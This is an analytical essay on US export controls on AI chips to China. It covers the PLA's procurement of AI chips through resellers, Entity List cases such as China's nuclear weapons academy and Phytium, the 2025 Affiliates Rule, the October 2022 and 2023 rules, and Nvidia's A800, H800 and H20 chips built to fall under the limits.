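Suppose a university lawfully buys forty GPUs for its computer-vision department. One laboratory uses them for a month to train a program that finds ships in satellite images, then sells the program to the navy. The navy receives only the program, so no chip crosses a border or changes hands when the work becomes military.

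The 2020 rule could have covered the original sale, because it counted an organisation that supports military end uses as a military end user. But the chip seller would have had to know about the naval work when it shipped the GPUs, which may have been before the laboratory had a contract. The rule also defined military end use in terms of military items, meaning goods on the US munitions list and related control lists. A targeting system is clearly a military item, but a program that translates speech or sorts reports may not be, even if its only customer is an army.

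In an April 2020 companion to its military end-user rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) acknowledged that when countries integrate civil and defence technology, industry finds it harder to determine whether a product will have a military use or user. The bureau responded in the military end-user rule by asking exporters for more diligence.

CSET warned that a policy aimed narrowly at chip sales to the PLA and the big state arms companies could leave China's AI defence industry intact, and would hardly affect the quality of what the PLA bought from it. Contract awards from 2023 and 2024 support that warning. Hundreds of companies and universities won AI work from the PLA in those years, and most of them faced no US sanctions.

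### The remedies CSET considered

One option was to target the intermediaries. CSET compared this to "whack-a-mole", because many other companies could replace a supplier that BIS had listed. Chips are also hard to track. Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* quotes the researchers as saying that chips in transit "do not carry an easily observable signature".

Sitonholy's case partly supports this. BIS put the company on the Entity List in April 2024 for acquiring and trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List*, 2024). That was 22 months after CSET's study and more than three years after the contracts. The listing still had some effect because it cut off one of China's largest distribution channels for Nvidia processors (Pan, *Tech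 war*, South China Morning Post). Slow action against a large distributor can hurt its military and civilian customers, but it does much less to stop a front company that can start again under another name.

CSET thought that the opposite course, ending all AI chip sales to China, could backfire. China accounted for about a quarter of the world's AI chip consumption, so American designers would lose billions of dollars a year, and CSET warned that the consequences for the industry could be "catastrophic". Taiwan and South Korea would also be very hard to persuade to join. These were forecasts, which CSET had no actual embargo to test against.

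The researchers proposed instead that the Commerce Department identify the chips that matter for training AI and control them by their physical and technical characteristics. They also wanted the countries that manufacture the chips, chiefly Taiwan and South Korea, to join in and screen buyers before export. This would have extended controls to GPUs and to shipments from foreign factories. It would not by itself have exposed an intermediary, because a licensing officer in Taipei reviewing an order from Sitonholy would have seen the same respectable distributor that Nvidia saw.

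CSET therefore wanted the US government to employ more people who could read Chinese procurement notices and company records. CSET's Fedasiuk told the news site FedScoop that this was "a resource problem". He expected South Korea and Taiwan to be willing partners. He doubted that new controls would make China try harder to build its own chips, since Beijing was already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in them.

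The report leaves open whether the United States should try to manage the PLA's access to chips at all, a question with "too many unknown variables to answer confidently". The US government sent Nvidia and AMD notices restricting certain exports in August 2022, and BIS issued a wider rule on 7 October, according to the law firm WSGR's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The rule adopted the technical limits that CSET had recommended but applied them almost country-wide, which CSET had warned against.

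## Blacklisted buyers before 2022: a nuclear weapons institute and a supercomputer designer

To apply the military end-user rule, exporters had to guess which Chinese customers were military, and the rule probably did not cover most of the 97 chips in CSET's contracts. The Entity List requires less guessing because BIS publishes the names. Even so, China's nuclear weapons institute was still buying American-designed chips more than twenty years after the Commerce Department listed it. Another company designed processors for a military supercomputer and did business with American and Taiwanese firms for years before BIS listed it.

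### How a name gets onto the list

The Commerce Department created the Entity List in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and later widened it to other threats, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. To add an organisation, the committee needs "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe it has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

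The committee can therefore act before any harm occurs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020) listed the Chinese software company Qihoo 360 because the committee saw a significant risk that the company would become involved in buying goods for military use. But the specific facts behind a listing usually concern something an organisation has already done, so most listings come late.

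Exporters need a licence to send the Chinese organisations in this section any item under US jurisdiction, and BIS's default is to refuse. The military end-user rule, by contrast, covered only a fixed list of goods.

### The nuclear weapons institute

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, in Sichuan province, researches, develops and tests China's nuclear weapons. The US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List on 30 June 1997, within five months of creating the list. Lin and Strumpf (2023) reviewed procurement documents for their Wall Street Journal article, *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, and found that the academy had bought American companies' chips at least a dozen times in the previous two and a half years.

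The purchases included Intel's Xeon Gold server processors and Nvidia's GeForce RTX gaming graphics cards. Shoppers could find versions of both on Taobao, one of China's largest online marketplaces. The chips all belonged to generations at least two years old, though China would have struggled to mass-produce many of them itself. The academy bought from resellers inside China, most of them small companies. Many of the chips went to its laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions.

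In one tender, from November 2020, the academy asked for computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, including four V100s, which were high-end GPUs for data centres. A tender is only a request for bids, so it does not prove that the academy received these particular systems.

Lin and Strumpf found at least 34 papers from the previous decade in which the academy's scientists mentioned using American chips. Nuclear experts told the reporters that at least seven described research that could help maintain a nuclear stockpile. Six of those concerned inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers set off small fusion reactions like the ones in a thermonuclear weapon. Countries that no longer test their warheads rely on computer codes instead, and refine them with such experiments. The research for one paper used an Intel Core i7-7800X processor and a GeForce GTX 1080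 Ti graphics card, parts suited to a gaming PC. Unlike award notices, the papers show that the academy had the chips and used them, but they don't show when it got them or from whom.

It is also unclear how many of the sales broke American law. Lin and Strumpf describe the academy as circumventing US restrictions, but they do not sort the purchases by where the chips were made, and US rules may never have covered chips made in Taiwan.

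Nvidia replied that these were general-purpose chips found in consumer products, and that with millions of PCs sold worldwide, no company could track where each one ended up. Intel said it followed the rules and its distributors and customers had to as well. BIS said the companies involved were responsible for checking, but conceded that for mass-market products "full visibility on ultimate end users is a large undertaking".

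Ian Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wanted to stop distributors from selling this technology when they did not know the end user. That might work for the V100, which distributors sell to a limited number of data centres. It would be harder for graphics cards sold on Taobao, because sellers would have to run background checks on gamers.

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, discussed the pre-2022 controls on military users in *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. He wrote that American companies had "reliably complied" with the controls, while networks of Chinese resellers had just as reliably supplied the military. The academy's purchases are consistent with his claim about resellers, but they provide little evidence of whether American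 companies complied, because a procurement record names at most the last seller, not the companies that handled the chip earlier.

Until June 2020 the list also omitted ten organisations that the academy owned, ran or was directly affiliated with, so an exporter who searched it for one of them, such as "Sichuan Dingcheng Material Trade", would have found nothing. BIS added the ten that month, saying that they had procured American goods for activities contrary to US interests. Four of them, including two trading companies, shared an address with the academy at 64 Mianshan Road in Mianyang, which BIS had also left out of the academy's own entry until the same rule.

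That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security also began reviewing licence applications for the academy under a presumption of denial, rather than case by case. The purchases that Lin and Strumpf counted came after this tightening.

### A processor designer with blacklisted relatives

The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (7 April 2021) described a supercomputer in south-west China that simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The Chinese company Phytium designed the supercomputer's processors with American software, and a factory in Taiwan made them. The article quotes Iain Boyd, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, which republished it at length (2021).

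The computer's owner, the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, was easy to identify as military. A PLA major general ran it, and it had been on the Entity List since 1999 for contributing to missile proliferation. The centre unveiled the "petascale" supercomputer, which could do about a quadrillion calculations a second, in May 2016. The Post's figure of one trillion is a thousand times too low. Designers of a hypersonic missile must analyse hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, and Boyd said the work could take a decade without supercomputers.

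Good public evidence shows that the centre used Phytium's chips. In papers published in 2018 and 2019, its scientists reported running their calculations on Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series. The evidence that the centre used the chips for hypersonic weapons work is weaker. The papers do not discuss such weapons, and the Post based that link on former officials and analysts, many of them anonymous. Their account is plausible, since the centre was already on the Entity List over missiles, and one named expert, Tai Ming Cheung of the University of California, San Diego, called the centre "a beating heart" of Chinese hypersonic research.

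Phytium presented itself as a commercial company that hoped to become a Chinese Intel. The state conglomerate China Electronics Corporation, the Tianjin city government and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a laboratory run by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, founded it in August 2014. The Commerce Department blacklisted the university and the supercomputing centre in 2015, but not Phytium.

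The listing of Phytium's founder did not cover Phytium because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a "legally distinct" standard. Under this standard, restrictions on a listed organisation also applied to any branch it opened under another name, but not to a company it set up as a separate legal entity, unless BIS listed that company too.

Foreign suppliers could therefore treat Phytium as an ordinary customer. Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, had Phytium as a client and gave it a "best paper" award at a conference in 2018. The Post also named Cadence's rival Synopsys in its account of Phytium's access to American design technology. Alchip, a Taiwanese firm, handled the last stage of design and dealt on Phytium's behalf with the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made the chips. The Post reported that the trade was not illegal.

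None of these suppliers dealt with the aerodynamics centre in the transactions the Post described. TSMC said it was not aware of having made any product destined for military use, and the analyst Mark Li told the Post, "It's not TSMC's job to be a policeman for the United States." Alchip's finance chief said that Phytium had signed an agreement that the chips were not for military use and had described its clients as civilian. A supplier in Taipei could not easily check such a promise. But Alchip had announced in 2018 that it had worked with "China's National Supercomputing Center", three years after that centre was blacklisted, and the aerodynamics scientists were publishing the names of their processors that same year. Suppliers could have learned a good deal by looking, but they had little reason to look while the business was legal.

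The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Phytium on 8 April 2021, the day after the article appeared, along with two other chip designers and four national supercomputing centres. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2021) says that all seven had procured American goods and were involved in activities that supported China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The notice mentions neither hypersonic missiles nor the aerodynamics centre, but Commerce officials named hypersonic weapons when they explained the decision to the Post.

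By then Phytium was more than six years old, and the supercomputer had been public knowledge for almost five years. The new licence requirement applied only to future transactions, so it did not affect the processors already running in Mianyang.

### What an inspector can see

The US government can also send officials to a buyer's premises to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. In China, these end-use checks depend on the Commerce Ministry's cooperation. If BIS cannot complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control, it can put the company on the Unverified List, which carries lighter restrictions than the Entity List.

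An inspector usually learns where to go from a licence or a shipping document. The graphics cards bought by the academy, a nuclear weapons institute, might have had neither. They entered China as ordinary stock, and the academy's name came up only when a small company answered its tender. No exporter would have listed the academy as the customer, so American officials had no declared destination to visit.

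An inspector at Phytium's offices would presumably have found engineers designing processors with licensed American software, as the company claimed. The military use began after the finished processors left Taiwan, so inspecting the offices would probably not have revealed it. Even in the aerodynamics centre's machine room, an inspector could have counted the servers but would have needed the job records and an honest operator to tell whether they had been used for work on an airliner's wing or a missile.

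This was already a problem when supercomputers were large and rare, unlike modern graphics cards, which fit in a rucksack. Domino Theory's *Remember the JH-7* quotes late-1990s findings by the House of Representatives, which cited reports that China had bought hundreds of supercomputers for its weapons programmes and that the United States was unsure where they were.

### The 50 percent rule and its suspension

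On 29 September 2025 BIS tried to stop listed organisations from buying through companies they owned. Its Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions on a listed organisation to any foreign company that it owned at least half of. BIS did not have to publish the company's name or put it to a committee vote. The rule did the same for companies owned by firms on the Military End User List and by certain people under Treasury sanctions. BIS copied the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury, which had long used it for financial sanctions.

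The Bureau of Industry and Security gave an example of how the rule adds up ownership stakes. Company A is on the Entity List with a presumption of denial and owns 35 percent of Company C. Company B is also listed, but with case-by-case review, and owns 15 percent of C. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers C, and A's stricter review policy applies. If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D as well, even though A and B together have an indirect stake of only 25 percent in it (50 percent of 50 percent).

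Exporters had to find out who owned each customer, not just search for its name, and BIS could hold them liable even for an honest mistake. An exporter that knew a listed organisation owned part of a customer, but not how much, had to find out the size of the stake, apply for a licence or find an exemption. A large minority stake or a shared board member counted as a red flag. BIS admitted that these checks would take more work, especially for privately held companies that published little.

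The rule brought more than 20,000 additional companies under Entity List restrictions, according to The Wire China, but BIS expected the rule's main provisions to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year. Either few exporters sold to these companies, or BIS assumed that most exporters would stop selling to them rather than apply for licences it would probably refuse.

The Affiliates Rule would have helped with some of the academy's affiliates, since BIS would not have needed to find and list each company the academy owned. It would not have covered the independent resellers, or Honor and iFlytek Digital, whose listed parents had sold them. Its effect on Phytium would have depended on how much of the company listed organisations owned, which the Post did not report and which changed over the years. A one-third stake held by the Tianjin supercomputing centre, for example, would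 have been a red flag but would not have triggered an automatic restriction.

The 50% ownership rule was in force for six weeks. Beijing objected angrily, and after trade talks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported. When that year ran out, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

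On the same day, China's Commerce Ministry made a matching concession, extending by two months its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) tied the decision to the latest round of trade talks. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reported that the two governments were formalising an extension of their trade truce before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. In 2025 BIS had argued that national security required the Affiliates Rule, or something stricter, but a year later the United States was bargaining over the rule in trade talks.

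During the suspension the "legally distinct" standard applies again. An exporter who knows that an unlisted subsidiary will pass the goods to its listed parent still needs a licence, but one who does not know can usually ship.

### The case for the list

The Entity List did hurt Phytium. TSMC halted supplies after the listing, according to Asia Economy's *First Enforcement of US Supercomputer Sanctions... TSMC Halts Supply to Phytium*. The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* adds that TSMC had no legal duty to stop, because BIS had not extended the foreign direct product rule to Phytium. TSMC stopped because it would look bad for a Taiwanese company to make chips that might help design weapons for use against Taiwan. A small reseller with no reputation to protect would feel much less pressure from the publicity around a listing.

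The academy was buying older chips in small lots from little-known dealers. This is an awkward way to equip a national laboratory, and the blacklist may be why the academy did it, though other laboratories also buy old hardware because it is cheap.

Blacklisting individual buyers also leaves most trade unaffected. Worldwide chip sales were $556 billion in 2021, according to industry figures cited by Lin and Strumpf, and over a third went to China, where few buyers design nuclear weapons. American chip companies generally argued that export controls cost them revenue and encouraged China to develop its own suppliers. After Phytium was blacklisted, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian similarly said that containment would only strengthen China's determination to innovate. Restricting seven organisations gives China less reason to replace American suppliers than restricting all Chinese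 buyers would.

Each listing restricts only the organisations it names, so unlisted buyers can keep buying. Other Chinese organisations with military ties were still buying American chip-design software in June 2021, two months after Phytium's listing, according to public records cited in Kharon's *Chinese military firms powered by US semiconductor chip design technology*. The Washington Post later counted more than 300 sales of American technology since 2019 to dozens of Chinese organisations involved in hypersonic and missile work. According to Joselgina's summary of the findings in *Development of Chinese Hypersonic Missile Supported by Advanced US Technology*, products from about 50 American companies had reached these organisations through intermediaries.

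The Entity List is still useful alongside country-wide controls because it covers goods too ordinary to restrict for everyone. The GTX 1080 Ti that the academy's scientists used for fusion research is far below BIS's October 2022 performance limit for all of China, so a shop in Chengdu can sell one to a student without a licence. If the card is under US jurisdiction, the Entity List makes it illegal to sell it to the nuclear weapons institute.

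## The country-wide rule of October 2022 and the chips redesigned to fit it

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, military or civilian, instead of relying on lists of buyers. It would normally refuse the licence. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a slightly altered chip that fell outside the rule, and BIS took about a year to respond.

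### From military-civil fusion to a rule for every buyer

The official reasons are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which cites military-civil fusion near the start. Gregory Allen made the case more bluntly in his article for CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Together they amount to this argument:

1. The PLA wants American AI chips and has military uses for them.
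2. Military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell which Chinese buyers are civilian and which serve the military.
3. Even when American companies refuse military customers, resellers inside China pass the chips on.
4. So a rule that covers only known military buyers will fail, and only a limit on all buyers can keep the chips from the PLA.

There is good evidence that the PLA wanted the chips. Allen relies on CSET's study of purchasing records from 2020, which found 24 contracts for AI chips. He also compares the PLA's AI drive to Project Maven, the Pentagon's 2017 programme to speed up its use of AI. Maven's staff found that the Defense Department's ordinary computers could not handle modern AI, and they spent a significant share of their budget, which later passed $250 million a year, on specialised systems. Allen writes that the PLA started its drive at about the same time and ran into the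 same problem. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many chips the PLA needed.

One member of the public objected that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but called such chips critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. Public evidence more easily supports the claim about design, which doesn't require the chips to be inside the weapon. The aerodynamics centre that bought Phytium's processors wanted them for a supercomputer.

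BIS claimed only that fusion had made it "much more challenging" to identify purely civilian sales. The PLA's contract awards support this, because hundreds of its AI suppliers were companies and universities that were not on any US list. Other buyers are easy to identify. China's nuclear weapons institute had been on the Entity List since 1997, and Kania and Laskai pointed out that many institutions advertise their work for the PLA. BIS's argument still holds if only some military suppliers are hard to identify, as long as those suppliers matter to the PLA.

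Resale is the best-supported part of the argument, and it hardly depends on military-civil fusion. The nuclear weapons institute is plainly military and still bought its chips from small dealers. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Allen said former Commerce and intelligence officials had told him that the Russian and Chinese militaries can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while American investigators may take years to uncover it, if they ever do.

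A country-wide rule may not stop illegal sales, since a dealer who will break a rule about military customers may also break one about all customers. But it changes where the offence takes place. If only named buyers need a licence, chips can enter China legally as ordinary stock and be sold illegally later, between two Chinese companies. A country-wide rule makes the unlicensed shipment into China illegal, so exporters and customs officers have something to check before the chips arrive. This advantage depends on enforcement. Allen told the commission that China evaded the controls most flagrantly on chips, and that BIS analysts did most of their work with Google searches and Microsoft Excel.

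BIS also had options between restricting only named buyers and restricting every buyer in China. It could have approved and inspected individual civilian data centres, or capped how many chips each buyer received. Both would have required reliable inspections in China, which BIS had struggled to carry out even for the buyers it licensed. This is a good practical reason to prefer a country-wide rule, though it does not show that nothing else could work.

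### The cost to civilians, and China's objection

A country-wide rule also stops sales that would have done no harm. Allen put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of China's GPU market at 95 percent in September 2022, so a Chinese hospital or start-up that lost access to their best chips had few other suppliers.

BIS answered that it had restricted very few products. Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export licensing, said in a public briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to limit commercial disruption. Allen told The Wire China that the restricted chips made up about one percent of worldwide chip sales. In its 2023 replies, BIS contrasted its "focused" controls with broad ones, such as controls on an entire country. This contrast is misleading for AI chips, because the rule applied to every buyer in the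 country for the few products it covered.

China's government rejected the security rationale. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said on 8 October 2022 that the United States was abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve its technological dominance, and that American companies would suffer too. That December, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. The US government replied that the organisation was the wrong place to settle national security issues. BIS has also denied that the controls were meant to protect American industry.

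Some American statements support part of China's complaint. Kendler told exporters that the United States would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of China and AI, "No way are we going to let them catch up," as Allen and Goldston record. If the aim is to slow Chinese AI as a whole, civilian laboratories are among the intended targets, and it matters much less whether anyone can tell them from military ones. A defender of the rule could reply that under military-civil fusion a lead in civilian AI is also a military lead. The evidence of chips reaching military laboratories does not establish that claim, which is broader than the one about resellers.

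### The two limits of October 2022

The rule applied to a chip only if it reached two limits, one of which was a processing performance score of 4,800. Exporters calculated the score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it was handling. BIS later named this measure total processing performance.

Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. A chip can typically do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so counting operations alone would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's modes give different scores, the highest one counts. The exporter must use the manufacturer's figures for "dense" calculations, which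 process every number in a grid. Nvidia advertises doubled figures for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the numbers, but those don't count under the rule.

The other limit was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) of bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. This total includes traffic in both directions over all of the chip's connections except those to its working memory. BIS included this limit because training a large model takes many chips, which must keep sharing their results.

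Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia's A100 is 4 percent over the performance limit. Its main links to other GPUs, which Nvidia calls NVLink, run at 600 GB/s, exactly the bandwidth limit. BIS seems to have based the limits on this chip. Allen told The Wire China that they matched the state of the art in early 2020. On his reading, the rule was supposed to freeze China at that level while everyone else moved on, so the rule would hurt China more each year.

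Nvidia kept the A100's processing speed in the A800, so the chip still scored 4,992, above the rule's processing limit. But Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, which connects the chip to other chips, to 400 GB/s. The A800's ordinary connection to the rest of the computer added 64 GB/s, for a total of 464 GB/s, below the 600 GB/s limit. The new rule required a licence only for chips that reached both limits, so the A800 did not need one.

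The H800 exposed a worse flaw. It was a version of the newer H100, which in its fastest form performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

This is more than three times the limit. Nvidia cut the speed of the links from 900 GB/s to 400, so the H800 also fell outside the rule. (The Congressional Research Service gives the cut as 600 to 400 for both chips, but among H100s only the slower plug-in version had 600 GB/s links.) The rule set no limit on processing as long as the links stayed slow. Nvidia could have kept selling China faster chips every year, so the rule did not freeze the performance of the chips China could buy.

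### What the slower links cost

Suppose a training run on A100s takes 100 days, and the chips spend ten of those days waiting for data from each other over NVLink. The A800's NVLink runs at two-thirds of the speed, so the waiting takes fifteen days and the whole run takes 105. The H800's NVLink was cut further relative to the H100's. If a 100-day run on H100s includes ten days of waiting, the same run on H800s includes 22 or 23 and takes about 112 days. Good engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next. NVLink also works mainly inside a server, which typically holds eight GPUs. Slower network cables connect the servers, and Nvidia's redesign left those unchanged.

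BIS similarly found in 2023 that chips below its limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Allen said that the slower links did not appear to be an especially large handicap for Chinese developers. The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025. Allen and Goldston write that DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until the 2023 revision.

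Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit operations, which mattered to weapon designers. According to its specifications, the H800 performs about 1 trillion of these operations a second, compared with 34 trillion for the H100, making it a poor chip for simulating explosions or airflow. The A800 kept the A100's full 64-bit speed.

### A year of lawful sales

The October 2022 rule made it harder to sell chips to buyers known to be military. It put GPUs that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second into a category of electronic devices that the military end-user rule already covered. This removed much of the doubt about whether that rule applied to chips like the A800.

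The rule also extended the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign-made goods for 28 organisations already on the Entity List. These included Phytium, iFlytek, the National University of Defense Technology and three of the Seven Sons. Neither the nuclear weapons institute nor the aerodynamics centre was among the 28. An A800 shipped straight from Taiwan to either of them may have been outside American jurisdiction, because the new provision for foreign-made AI chips applied only to chips that reached the limits.

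Another control covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as machines capable of at least 100 thousand trillion 64-bit operations a second, or twice that at 32 bits, in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a small warehouse. At the A800's peak 64-bit speed of 19.5 trillion operations a second, roughly 5,100 of them in that space would qualify. But an exporter needed a licence under this control only if it knew the chips were for a supercomputer, and a Chinese distributor could buy them a few hundred at a time.

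For about a year, any unlisted Chinese buyer could lawfully obtain chips nearly as good as the ones BIS had banned, unless the seller knew of a military purpose. A university could fill a computing centre with A800s and later win a PLA contract. The country-wide rule was supposed to replace judging each customer by name and stated purpose, but exporters of the A800 and H800 were back to doing that.

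The PLA had a lawful route to these chips that year, but it may not have obtained many of them. Most of the buyers were probably the internet companies and laboratories they claimed to be.

### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new limits on 17 October 2023. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) says that BIS removed bandwidth as a test for restricted chips. Under the new limits, a data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were. The limits covered both the A800 and the H800.

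With only that limit, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several smaller ones and sold them together. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The A100 covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. If it were cut into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.04. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, so all three would need one. If the A100 were cut into four, each chip would score only 1,248, too low to need a licence. BIS presumably thought that joining so many small chips together would be too inefficient to worry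 about.

Below these limits BIS created a middle range. An exporter had to notify it before shipping such a chip to China, and BIS had 25 days to let the sale proceed or demand a licence. For data-centre chips the limits were:

| Requirement | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
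| Notification | 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

BIS exempted chips for gaming and other consumer uses if they scored below 4,800. The fastest gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 at about 5,280, required notification. This was a sensible precaution because the nuclear weapons institute had been buying gaming cards, though the ones it is known to have used were much slower.

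The revision also required a licence to send restricted chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were to be delivered. BIS had seen reports of Chinese firms buying through foreign subsidiaries.

### How the H20 slipped under the new lines

Nvidia announced three more chips for China in November 2023. The most important was the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer working cores. It performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second:

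148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 scores 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the middle range begins for most chips. A chip scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 still needed notification if its density was 3.2 or more. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, and turning off cores lowers the score without changing the area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is only about 2.9. The L20 and L2 are also just below the thresholds. The L20 scores about 1,912 with a density of 3.14, and the L2 scores 1,544.

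The table compares the chips, using Nvidia's published speeds for the fastest version of each.

| Chip | Total processing performance | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence under 2022 limits? | Licence under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
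| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20's calculated performance was just below the range in which BIS could review sales, so under the published limits Nvidia needed neither a licence nor a notification to sell it. Allen had placed the chip within that range in an interview with The Wire China soon after it was announced. In 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia to apply for licences, but it later allowed sales of the H20 and the stronger H200 on conditions.

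Allen was right that the H20 was a much weaker chip than the H800. Ten thousand H20s would need about four months to train a model with 70 billion weights, compared with about 18 days for ten thousand H100s working at the same share of their top speed.

For running a finished model the result is quite different, because memory is usually the tighter limit and neither rule measured it. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 4 trillion bytes a second, against 80 gigabytes and 3.35 trillion for the H100. To produce each new word or piece of a word for a single user, the chips must read through all of the model's weights. With that 70-billion-weight model split over two chips, each reads 70 gigabytes per step:

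H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds, or about 57 steps a second

H100: 70 ÷ 3,350 = 0.0209 seconds, or about 48 steps a second

The H20 is faster than the H100 when serving few users, despite having only 15 percent of its processing power. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the weights for all of them. BIS had also dropped the bandwidth test, so Nvidia could give the H20 full-speed links of 900 GB/s. The 2023 limits were therefore much better at restricting the training of new models than the use of existing ones. A military office that wants to sort reports or translate intercepted speech mostly needs to use existing models.

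### Chipmaking equipment

The October 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking machines, because blocking chip sales would achieve little for long if China could make equivalents. It required licences for American tools and parts going to Chinese factories able to make logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips above set levels. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in March 2023. Companies in those two countries and the United States together make nearly 90 percent of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, called the three countries' agreement a political success but noted that Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American measure. For example, they did not forbid their citizens to work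 in advanced Chinese factories. Spare parts were another weakness. Allen told The Wire China that the Biden administration was counting on the loss of parts and servicing to cripple production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. But in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that SMIC had made. BIS extended the controls to more types of equipment that October.

### Buying before the deadline

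Each new limit was announced before it took effect, and Chinese buyers took advantage of the delay. Nvidia and AMD received their notices in August 2022, but the rule's chip provisions did not take effect until 21 October. An exporter told BIS that companies building complete computers with the chips had received no such notices. Kendler would not comment on the notices, but confirmed that 21 October was the last day to ship those computers to China without a licence. Companies could therefore ship finished servers to China for weeks after Nvidia had lost permission to send the chips inside them.

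When companies asked for longer to prepare, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts. It still gave a month's notice of the 2023 revision. Nvidia then disclosed on 24 October that the government had made the licence requirement for its main data-centre chips effective immediately.

By then these last-minute windows hardly mattered, because Chinese companies had been able to buy A800s and H800s for most of a year. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said it had enough of them to last several years, according to Allen. He argued that American chipmakers had made some of their future sales early, so their later losses in China would overstate what the controls had cost them. The Congressional Research Service says stockpilers were also helped by antitrust terms that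 Beijing set in 2020, which require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs.

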